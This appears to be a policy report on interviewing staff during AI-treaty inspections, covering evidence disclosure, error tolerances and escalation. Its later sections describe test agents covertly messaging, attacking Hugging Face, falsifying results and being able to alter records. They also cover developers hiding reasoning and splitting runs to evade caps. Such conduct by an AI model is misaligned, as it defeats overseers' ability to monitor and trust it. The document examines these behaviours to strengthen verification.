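Inspectors who hold chip logs and other records have to decide when to show them to the people they question. An engineer who sees a log before she answers may repeat it, whether she is lying or only unsure, and in that case her answer adds no new information. The protocol below therefore collects each person's account before comparing it with the records. It combines proposals for AI agreements with police research, and nobody appears to have tried it on AI staff.

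### A protocol in seven steps

1. Receive the declaration and the hashed logs. The developer submits its declaration, and inspectors check that it has deposited the hourly hashes of its logs. This fixes the developer's version before anyone learns what the inspectors will ask. If interviews came first, the developer could debrief its staff and write a declaration to fit what they had said.
2. Prepare the expected answers. For each question, inspectors write down the answer that the declaration implies, the error they will accept and the records that could settle a mismatch. An inspector who hears "about three weeks" before doing this can decide that it is close enough to 28 days, or that it isn't, depending on how far she trusts the developer.
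3. Interview people separately. Matching accounts are useful only if people gave them independently. In a group meeting, junior staff may go along with their manager, and private interviews afterwards could not undo that.
4. Ask for free recall before specific questions. The inspector asks the engineer to describe the run from launch to finish in her own words, leaving out the subjects that the parties have agreed to protect. Only then does she ask about dates, chips and checkpoints. If she began with "Did the network fault in the second week delay you?", she could not tell later whether the engineer had remembered the fault or borrowed it from the question.
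5. Record each answer before showing any record. The inspector reads back a short note, the engineer corrects it, and they seal it with the time. If the engineer saw the log first, nobody would know what she had remembered without it. The same applies to the declaration, so the check on a supervised computer, in which employees read what their employer has declared, should wait until after this step.
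6. Show the record and ask for an explanation. The engineer may have made a mistake, or the record may be wrong. Inspectors who skip this step could spend weeks on a mismatch that she could have explained in a sentence. They should show only what the question needs, because the developer may learn from her what evidence they hold.
7. Interview again or inspect. Inspectors test the explanation against something the engineer did not supply, such as a colleague's account, a repair ticket or the equipment itself. If they went to the site first, staff would learn what they suspected before giving an account. An exception is evidence that someone could destroy, such as a disk of checkpoints, which inspectors should secure before the first interview.

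### Why free recall comes first

Open questions give people time to reconstruct an event in their minds and let them choose what to report. The College of Policing's *Witnesses' own words and open questioning* (2020), a guideline for police officers in England and Wales, draws on ten laboratory studies, some of them with students. It concludes that open questions tended to produce more, and more accurate, information than closed ones. The Australian Psychological Society's *Investigative interviewing* warns that interviewers usually cannot undo the damage of avoiding open questions. This is the main reason not to leave free recall until the end.

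Free recall also leaves gaps. As *The Segmented Interview* explains, honest people may struggle to remember distant events or leave out details that seem too minor to mention. An engineer might not say that her run started from another model's weights, because everyone on her team works that way. That detail could reveal that a run was split to stay under the cap, so the inspector still has to ask about it directly.

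### Why inspectors should hold evidence back

In one experiment in *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, Hartwig (2005) compared the effects of revealing evidence at the start of an interview and at the end. The suspects were played by 58 students. Some stole money from a briefcase in a shop, while others went to the same shop on an innocent errand that required them to touch the briefcase. The interviewer had witness reports and fingerprints that placed every suspect in the shop.

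Another 116 people watched the recordings and judged who was lying. They were right 61.7% of the time after late disclosure of the evidence and 42.9% after early disclosure. Suspects who heard the evidence first fitted their stories to it, whether guilty or innocent. When the evidence came last, the guilty were more likely to leave out the shop or the briefcase, or to deny having been near them, while the innocent mentioned them freely. Even with late disclosure, observers recognised only about 54% of the truthful accounts, so they would have accused many innocent people.

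In a second experiment, 82 police trainees each questioned one mock suspect. Half of the trainees had received about three hours of training in asking about the evidence without revealing it. For example, if a witness had seen the suspect's car near the scene, the trainee would first ask whether the suspect had a car and where they had driven it that day. Trained interviewers judged 85.4% of suspects correctly, and untrained interviewers 56.1%. The training led liars, but not truth tellers, to contradict the evidence more often. In a separate study, experienced detectives who questioned suspects in their own way were right 56.7% of the time, close to chance. Inspectors should therefore not rely on whether an engineer seems honest.

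*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) also found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more when interviewers revealed it late or gradually than when they revealed it early. It urges considerable caution about the size of some effects because small studies appeared to have distorted them. The review *Verbal Lie Detection* reports that the most successful approach in one study was to move from vague to specific evidence. An inspector could first mention evidence that some of the "idle" chips were busy in January, and name the racks and hours only if the engineer had no explanation.

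The method would work less well on engineers briefed by a company's lawyers than on these students. The students did not know what evidence the interviewer had, but an engineer would know that her employer had handed over the chip logs, and could study them beforehand. Holding the logs back during the interview would help inspectors tell whether she was remembering events or repeating the logs. It would not surprise a well-prepared liar, though a colleague's answer or a supplier's invoice might. The students also described something they had just done, whereas engineers would describe events up to three months old, so honest engineers would contradict the records more often.

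Liars would probably be rarer too. If one interviewee in 20 were lying, and the 85.4% accuracy held equally for liars and truth tellers, about three quarters of the people inspectors judged to be lying would be honest. A contradiction is therefore a reason to check further, and inspectors need to decide beforehand how large a contradiction must be to prompt a check.

### How to set tolerances

A tolerance is the error that inspectors will accept in an answer before they call it a discrepancy. They could estimate it by asking staff about an older run whose records both sides accept. If 38 of 40 engineers gave the run's length to within four days, four days would be a reasonable tolerance for a similar question asked after a similar delay.

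Inspectors also need to know how large an error must be to matter. The declared run in the example took 8e24 FLOP, so 25% more chips, time or tokens would bring it to the cap of 1e25. Inspectors cannot use a question to test compliance with the cap if honest people commonly get the answer wrong by more than 25%. The figures for honest error in the table are invented.

| Question | Honest error | Error that could hide a breach of the cap | What inspectors should do |
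|---|---|---|---|
| How long did the run last? | 4 days | About 7 days | Treat "about three weeks" as a discrepancy, because it differs from 28 days by seven |
| How many chips did it use? | 10% | About 25% | Accept 8,500 chips, but ask about 12,000 |
| How many tokens did it process? | 40% from memory, 2% from notes | About 25% | Let the engineer consult her notes after she has answered from memory |
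| Which weights did it start from? | None, for the engineer who launched it | Any difference | Ask about every mismatch |

Several people's answers are more useful than one. Suppose 95% of honest answers fall within the tolerance, and inspectors ask five people the same question. If all five answer honestly, there is a 23% chance that at least one answer will fall outside the tolerance, but only about a 0.1% chance that three or more will. This assumes that their errors are independent, which would not be true if, for example, all five checked the same wrong calendar entry.

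A developer that knew the tolerance could cheat within it, for instance by understating the computation in every run by 9%. Inspectors should therefore record small differences and check whether most are understatements. If honest errors are equally likely to be too high or too low, at least 11 out of 12 errors would be understatements only about three times in 1,000. However, people may tend to round down, and the trial on an older run should show whether they do.

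### How much a discrepancy shows

Inspectors can combine their evidence with Bayes' rule, which updates the chance of a violation according to how often each finding occurs in guilty and honest cases. Suppose that they begin with a 5% chance of a violation. An interview discrepancy appears in 60% of violations and 15% of honest cases, while a power discrepancy appears in 50% of violations and 2% of honest cases. All of these figures are assumptions. If the two kinds of discrepancy arise independently, the odds of a violation are

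(5 ÷ 95) × (60 ÷ 15) × (50 ÷ 2) ≈ 5.3 to 1

or about 84%. The same calculation is easier to follow as a count of 10,000 inspections.

| Finding | Violations | Honest cases | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any interview | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Interview discrepancy | 300 | 1,425 | 17% |
| Interview and independent power discrepancies | 150 | About 29 | 84% |
| Both discrepancies, where one mistake causes both in honest cases | 150 | 190 | 44% |

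An interview discrepancy alone more than triples the probability of a violation, but most developers that produce one are still honest. A power discrepancy is much stronger evidence because honest developers rarely produce one. The assumed 2% rate of power discrepancies among honest developers may be too low for some comparisons, because the conversion from electricity to computation can vary widely. At 10%, the probability of a violation given both discrepancies would fall from 84% to 51%.

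The last row shows what happens when the evidence is not independent. Suppose a clerk leaves 128 servers, or 1,024 chips, out of the declaration of a lawful run. The declaration lists 8,192 chips, but the run used 9,216. An engineer who correctly remembers "about 9,200" gives a figure more than 10% above the declared one. The site meter also shows about 12.7 MW instead of the expected 11.3 MW. An inspector might count these as two reasons for suspicion, but the clerk's omission produced both. With the omitted chips included, the run took about 8.9e24 FLOP, still under the cap.

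In the extreme case, every power discrepancy at an honest developer comes from a wrong chip count that also causes an interview discrepancy. Then all 190 honest developers with a power discrepancy (2% of 9,500) also have an interview discrepancy, instead of the 29 that independence would predict, and the chance of a violation when both discrepancies appear is 44% instead of 84%. Before multiplying, inspectors should therefore list what the two comparisons have in common, such as a chip count, a clock or a start date, and check that first. Here they would count the chips, correct the declaration and see whether either discrepancy remained.

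The answer also depends on the starting probability. A state that put the chance of a violation at 1% would reach 50% after both independent findings, while a rival that started at 20% would reach 96%. The same findings could not settle this disagreement. An agreement would work better if it specified which findings lead to which response, rather than setting a probability at which the parties must act.

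### From clarification to referral

Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings, starting with a request for clarification and then a focused investigation of the people, sites or activities in doubt. The ladder below divides that investigation into smaller steps.

| Response | What inspectors do | Reason to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Ask the developer about the mismatch | It gives no answer, or one that conflicts with another record |
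| Documents | Request tickets, invoices and job records | Documents are missing or do not match their hashes |
| Second interview | Question the same person again, along with colleagues | Accounts conflict, or depend on something only a visit could confirm |
| Site visit | Count chips, examine equipment or repeat a test | Physical evidence contradicts the explanation, or the developer refuses entry |
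| Referral | Send the evidence and the developer's reply to the parties | The parties decide what to do |

Even a request for clarification can expose an employee. If inspectors ask only about the fourth week of the run, the developer may guess that the training lead remembered it lasting three weeks. Inspectors could instead ask for the same information about several weeks, including some on which nobody's answers conflicted.

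Odinot, Memon and colleagues found that witnesses recalled new details when interviewed a second time. The number of errors also rose, but there was little loss of overall accuracy. Inspectors should therefore not treat every change in an engineer's account as a sign of lying. They should ask what prompted the new detail, since she may have checked her calendar or spoken to a company lawyer.

During a focused investigation, inspectors could temporarily question more people or sample more chips. Baker and colleagues compare this with the IAEA's practice of re-establishing a facility's whole inventory after some ambiguous findings, which is slow and costly. The expense would give developers a reason to keep accurate records. Recounting the chips at an AI data centre would be a comparatively cheap way to remove the shared error in the earlier example.

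If the doubt remained, inspectors could ask for more intrusive checks. Baker and colleagues suggest that a test that normally reveals only whether a developer complied could release more detail, and that more people could read the declarations, starting with the developer's own staff. At the extreme, inspectors would read the code themselves, and the developer would lose the confidentiality it had been promised. The developer may reasonably refuse this if the only discrepancy is a date that one engineer remembered differently.

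In an emergency, inspectors could demand that the developer turn off some or all of its chips while they investigate. At the rental price of $2 per H100 per hour that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, shutting down all 16,384 chips in the example cluster would waste about $790,000 of chip time a day and interrupt service to customers. It would not stop a violation on undeclared chips. A shutdown makes more sense when a dangerous run may be under way than when the dispute is about a run that has already ended.

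Baker and colleagues also propose partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, to deter a state from hiding a large violation among many ambiguous small ones. But with these figures, penalising every interview discrepancy would mean penalising an honest developer about five times out of six. Partial penalties are easier to defend when the small differences repeatedly favour the developer, as in the example of 11 out of 12.

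### Innocent errors as a political weapon

A rival state could turn honest mistakes into accusations. It might leak that "a senior engineer contradicted the declaration", demand repeated investigations to slow a competitor and see its secrets, or use the dispute as an excuse to leave the agreement. An inspected state could dismiss every real discrepancy as a lapse of memory. Wasil and colleagues leave open how an international body should handle suspected violations and keep responses proportionate, so the safeguards here are suggestions.

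The parties could first send disputes to a standing commission of technical experts from both sides, meeting in private. Baker and colleagues quote Krass, who argued in a 1985 arms control study that such a commission should be "entirely on the side of preserving agreements" and deal promptly with ambiguities and technical violations. The commission could correct a clerical omission before politicians commented on it publicly. It might also delay action on a real violation, so each case would need a deadline after which either state could refer it to the parties.

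Developers could have a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, to correct a declaration without penalty. The original would stay on file, and inspectors would count the corrections. Without this record, a violator could declare whatever figures it liked and amend them only when someone noticed. Inspectors could report the size of each discrepancy, the tolerance they had set beforehand and the developer's explanation, but not the employee's name or the inspectors' estimate of the chance of a violation. Both states should face the same tolerances and the same annual limit on focused investigations.

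Inspectors also need protection from their own assumptions. In *When the Evidence Is Incorrect*, van Beek, Bull and Chen (2021) watched 50 Dutch police interviewers question students about a staged crime. The interviewers unknowingly presented a false witness statement. When the students tried to correct it, 11 interviewers took up the correction, 35 responded neutrally and four dismissed it. Interviewers with more experience or the full training course were less likely to take it up. An AI inspectorate could assign an inspector who had not done the interview to look for reasons the record might be wrong.

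The agreement could also forbid referral on interview evidence alone and require a conflicting record that the developer does not control. This would protect honest developers from a single confused or resentful employee. But it would also protect a developer whose violation left no such record, for instance one that falsely described the purpose of a run. A less strict rule would allow referral when at least two people who had not worked together gave the same specific account, and the developer could not produce documents that should exist if its explanation were true.

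## Interviews when AI agents do much of the research

Interviews can expose a violation because several people usually know something about it. If AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, do part of the work, fewer people may know. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. By "leads", Anthropic means work that it rates AL4 on its own scale and that people still supervise. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the same kind of system both did the work and rated it.

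METR has since studied how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a likely range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Neither this estimate nor Anthropic's measures how many people know about each project. If the same staff use agents to run three times as many projects, each project has fewer potential witnesses, even though the company employs as many as before.

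### How automation reduces the number of witnesses

The table extends the earlier sampling example, in which each person who knows of a violation has a 10% chance of revealing it.

| Staff on the project | Staff who know of the violation | Chance that 30 random interviews reveal it | Chance that interviewing everyone reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| 60 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
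| 60 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

If agents replaced four in five people throughout the project, 30 interviews would work as well as before, because the same share of the staff would know about a violation. But inspectors could no longer compensate by interviewing more people. The last row is worse because a violator would probably use agents first for the work it most wants to hide. Four people would also be easier to coach than 20.

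Some human witnesses would remain. Executives would still decide what the company builds, and people would still install chips, repair cooling equipment and pay electricity bills. Someone would also give the agents their tasks and approve their requests for computing power.

Automation therefore weakens some uses of interviews more than others. A technician can still reveal a hidden data centre or a cluster that was busy when the developer declared it idle. But she can't say which weights a run started from, and the engineer who would once have known may have let an agent choose them.

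### What to ask the people who supervise agents

Suppose a researcher tells an agent to improve a model's programming score. The agent trains the model in a run of 8e24 FLOP, then requests 8,192 chips for a second run of the same size that starts from the first run's final weights. The researcher reads a one-page summary, which doesn't mention the starting weights, and approves the request. The resulting model has received 1.6e25 FLOP, which is over a cumulative cap of 1e25, even though no person decided to split the training into two runs.

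If an inspector asks the researcher whether the second run continued from the first, she can truthfully say she doesn't know. The inspector should then ask what she read before approving the second run and who could have told her more.

| Question | Best person to ask | Violation it bears on | Record that should agree | What an honest person may not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the agent's task, and in what words? | Researcher who supervises the agent | Forbidden research under a harmless label | First instruction in the agent's transcript | Tasks that the agent passed to other agents |
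| Who approved the chips it used? | Head of the allocation team | Run without a licence | Approval ticket | Whether the agent used them for something else |
| What did you read before approving the run? | The person who approved it | Split run or false declaration | The summary and the time she opened it | What the summary left out |
| Which results did no person review? | Research managers | Undeclared run or capability | Transcripts and reports that nobody opened | Work by other teams' agents |
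| Could an agent start a training run without approval? | Infrastructure engineer | Undeclared run | Permission settings and scheduler records | Permissions that someone granted briefly |
| Who can edit or delete transcripts? | System administrators | Altered records | Access lists | Access that an agent obtained without permission |

The inspector can check the third answer against the approval records. If a supervisor says she read every request carefully, but the records show she approved 400 in an eight-hour day, she spent at most 72 seconds on each on average. She may still have read the requests for the few large runs carefully, so the inspector should ask about one of those.

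An agreement could also preserve human witnesses by requiring people to make certain decisions. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors prevent AI systems from starting training runs or authorising new deployments, and monitor how much computing power a company uses to run its models internally. If a named person had to approve every run above a certain size, inspectors would have someone to question about each one. The approval form should list the starting weights, the number of chips and the expected FLOP, so that the approver has to see them before approving the run. Under this rule, a job that an agent launched by itself would be a violation even if it was small and harmless.

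### Agents' transcripts as evidence

An agent's transcript records its instructions, the actions it took and the results it received. It may also include the agent's chain of thought, the text it generates while working out what to do. A transcript can contain details that a supervisor can't give an interviewer, such as which file the agent loaded. Unlike an ordinary log, it may also include a reason for that choice.

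In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately but had found a way to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used transcripts to investigate the incident at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits.

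OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. For the first two visits, it selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the first set.

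To check whether the larger set was complete, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts covered slightly over 90% of activity on the board.

Treaty inspectors could use a similar test on a developer that gave them its agents' transcripts. They could pick 100 jobs at random from the scheduler and ask for the transcript of the agent that launched each. If the developer were missing transcripts for at least 3% of jobs, it would have less than a 5% chance of producing all 100. But the test would miss any job that didn't appear in the scheduler.

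The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, asking about their impressions of the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data. The interviews mainly helped the investigators understand the records, which may become a common purpose of interviews as agents do more of the work. An inspector needs to know how a developer selected 285 transcripts to judge what the other thousand might contain.

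With this material, the investigators could reconstruct the main events. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, and they could report the agents' recorded reasons for joining. But OpenAI had defined the period under investigation, and the parties had agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI has said that its agents used similar boards during training from May and broke into more of its own systems after the period ended, but the investigation covered neither. Inspectors working under the same terms could establish what happened in one fortnight without learning whether it had happened before.

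Transcripts can also be false. About 7% of these transcripts contained results that agents had falsified, all of them small, obvious tests. Wijk and colleagues looked for more extensive falsification and found none, but couldn't rule it out. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had enough control over the system to change messages relatively easily, though the investigators thought significant changes were unlikely.

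If OpenAI had deposited hourly hashes of the board and transcripts somewhere its agents couldn't reach, as proposed earlier for chip logs, the investigators could have checked whether those records were later changed. Such protection is needed beyond this incident. METR's *Updates* lists a post of 6 October arguing that developers should protect the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure. It also lists two three-week exercises that found new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents. Inspectors shouldn't assume that a transcript is accurate just because no person at the company had a reason to alter it.

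Transcripts would also take inspectors a long time to read. Many of those from OpenAI ran to millions of tokens. If 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens, and a person read 20,000 tokens an hour, reading them would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI agents, and did not notice errors the agents made for some time. In one case, an agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart.

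### The access that evaluators want and receive

The July investigation looked back at one incident. METR also wants developers to provide evidence regularly about AI systems they use internally. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes assessments of three subjects:

- Alignment, which covers the developer's internal incidents and whether its training may have suppressed signs of worse behaviour.
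- Control, or whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- How much AI automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company.

An agreement that restricted automated AI research would need evidence on the last of these. METR published its approach to these assessments on 14 October 2026, and Anthropic announced the next day that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that this should narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR researchers received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague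 who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

These terms are better for interviewing than those of the July investigation, because METR's researchers can follow up on a remark weeks later. But the exceptions would cause problems for a treaty inspector. To estimate a run's FLOP from its token count, she needs to know how many parameters the model uses for each token, which a developer could withhold as an architectural detail. An agreement should list the few technical facts that inspectors always receive.

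Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can require METR to remove information in certain categories. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, to avoid helping other developers. Researchers at both organisations had that evidence and were still very uncertain about what it meant.

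METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, which METR thought the models might already have crossed. In an international agreement, a rival state would have to accept or reject such a finding without seeing most of the evidence for it. It might ask to choose the inspectors itself, and the developer would then want to withhold even more.

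*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives another reason why outsiders may struggle to settle such disputes. Cotra, one of the July investigators, writes in a personal capacity that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly confirm or refute. An inspector can't yet check a claim that a company's agents are safe in the way she can check that a named person approved a run, however many of the company's staff agree with the claim.

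### Questioning the AI system itself

If an agent did the work, an inspector might want to question it. She could ask the same question in 100 separate sessions with no risk that earlier sessions would affect later answers, and she would not need to arrange asylum for the agent. But the agent that launched a run in February may no longer exist in April. A new session of the same model usually has no memory of the work beyond what its operator gives it. If it reads the old transcript and explains why the agent chose certain weights, it is interpreting a document that the inspector could read herself.

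The developer also controls the model and could train it to give certain answers about its work, add hidden instructions to the session or substitute a different model. A hundred matching answers would count as one piece of evidence if the same training produced them all. Interviewing the model in the trusted facility described earlier for repeating evaluations would rule out a substitute model and hidden instructions, but not trained answers.

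Sometimes the model isn't available to interview. Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a reasonable safety measure, but a violator could give the same reason for keeping a model from inspectors. An agreement could require the developer to preserve the weights and let inspectors run them in isolation.

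A model's chain of thought may reveal more than its answers. In the transcripts from July, agents openly discussed falsifying records, perhaps partly because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. A developer could remove this source of evidence by training its model to produce harmless-looking reasoning. If the reports of harder-to-monitor models that the European Commission raised with developers are right, newer models may already provide less of this evidence.

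Inspectors could still use a model's answers as leads. Suppose they ask it to list the files that a second run would have needed, and it names a checkpoint missing from the declaration. They could look for that checkpoint in the storage records without having to trust the model. They could also test the model with questions about an older run whose records both sides accept. A good score would show that the model can answer accurately, but not that it would do so about a run the developer wanted to hide.

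### Models that refuse forbidden work

Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to follow principles the parties have agreed on, such as refusing to violate international agreements. They expect this to be feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of research and substantial effort. For more capable systems it may be extremely difficult, because it resembles the general problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

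Such a model could help interviewers as well as prevent violations. If the developer's agents refused to work on a run over the cap, the developer would have to give the work to people or retrain the agents, and either would create more human witnesses. An inspector could ask whether anyone had trained a version that no longer refused, and who had requested that version.

The refusal works only if the model can recognise the violation. A developer could give two agents one run each without telling them that the runs belong together. Each agent would see a run of 8e24 FLOP, below the cap of 1e25, although the combined total exceeds it. Compartmentalising work this way is easier with agents than with people, because agents do not notice what their colleagues are doing unless they can communicate. The developer could also avoid the refusal by using a model without the restriction, so inspectors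 would have to check which model did the work.

Agents could report violations to inspectors instead of only refusing. Developers would object that an agent able to contact outsiders could leak company secrets. False reports would be another problem. If a company ran a million agent sessions a quarter and one in 10,000 produced a false report, inspectors would receive 100 of them each quarter. The reports could go first to a secure system on the company's premises, where inspectors would look for supporting records before questioning any staff.

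### AI systems that read for inspectors

Whole-Lab Inspection would use AI agents to search company records, including transcripts, for possible violations. The July investigation gives some idea of how well this might work. Wijk and colleagues say that the investigation could not have been done in the time available without AI, but that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

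The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

Inspectors should therefore not rely only on the developer's own model. They could have two models from different companies read the same records and compare the results. They could also add invented violations to a copy of the records and count how many the models find. If the models found 45 out of 50, inspectors could estimate that the models miss about one in ten violations of that kind, though a real violator might hide its work better than the test writers did.

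A person should read the original transcript passage before anyone uses it to question an employee. For example, a model might report that a supervisor approved a forbidden run when the transcript shows only that one agent told another she had. The inspector should compare the passage with the approval ticket before questioning her.
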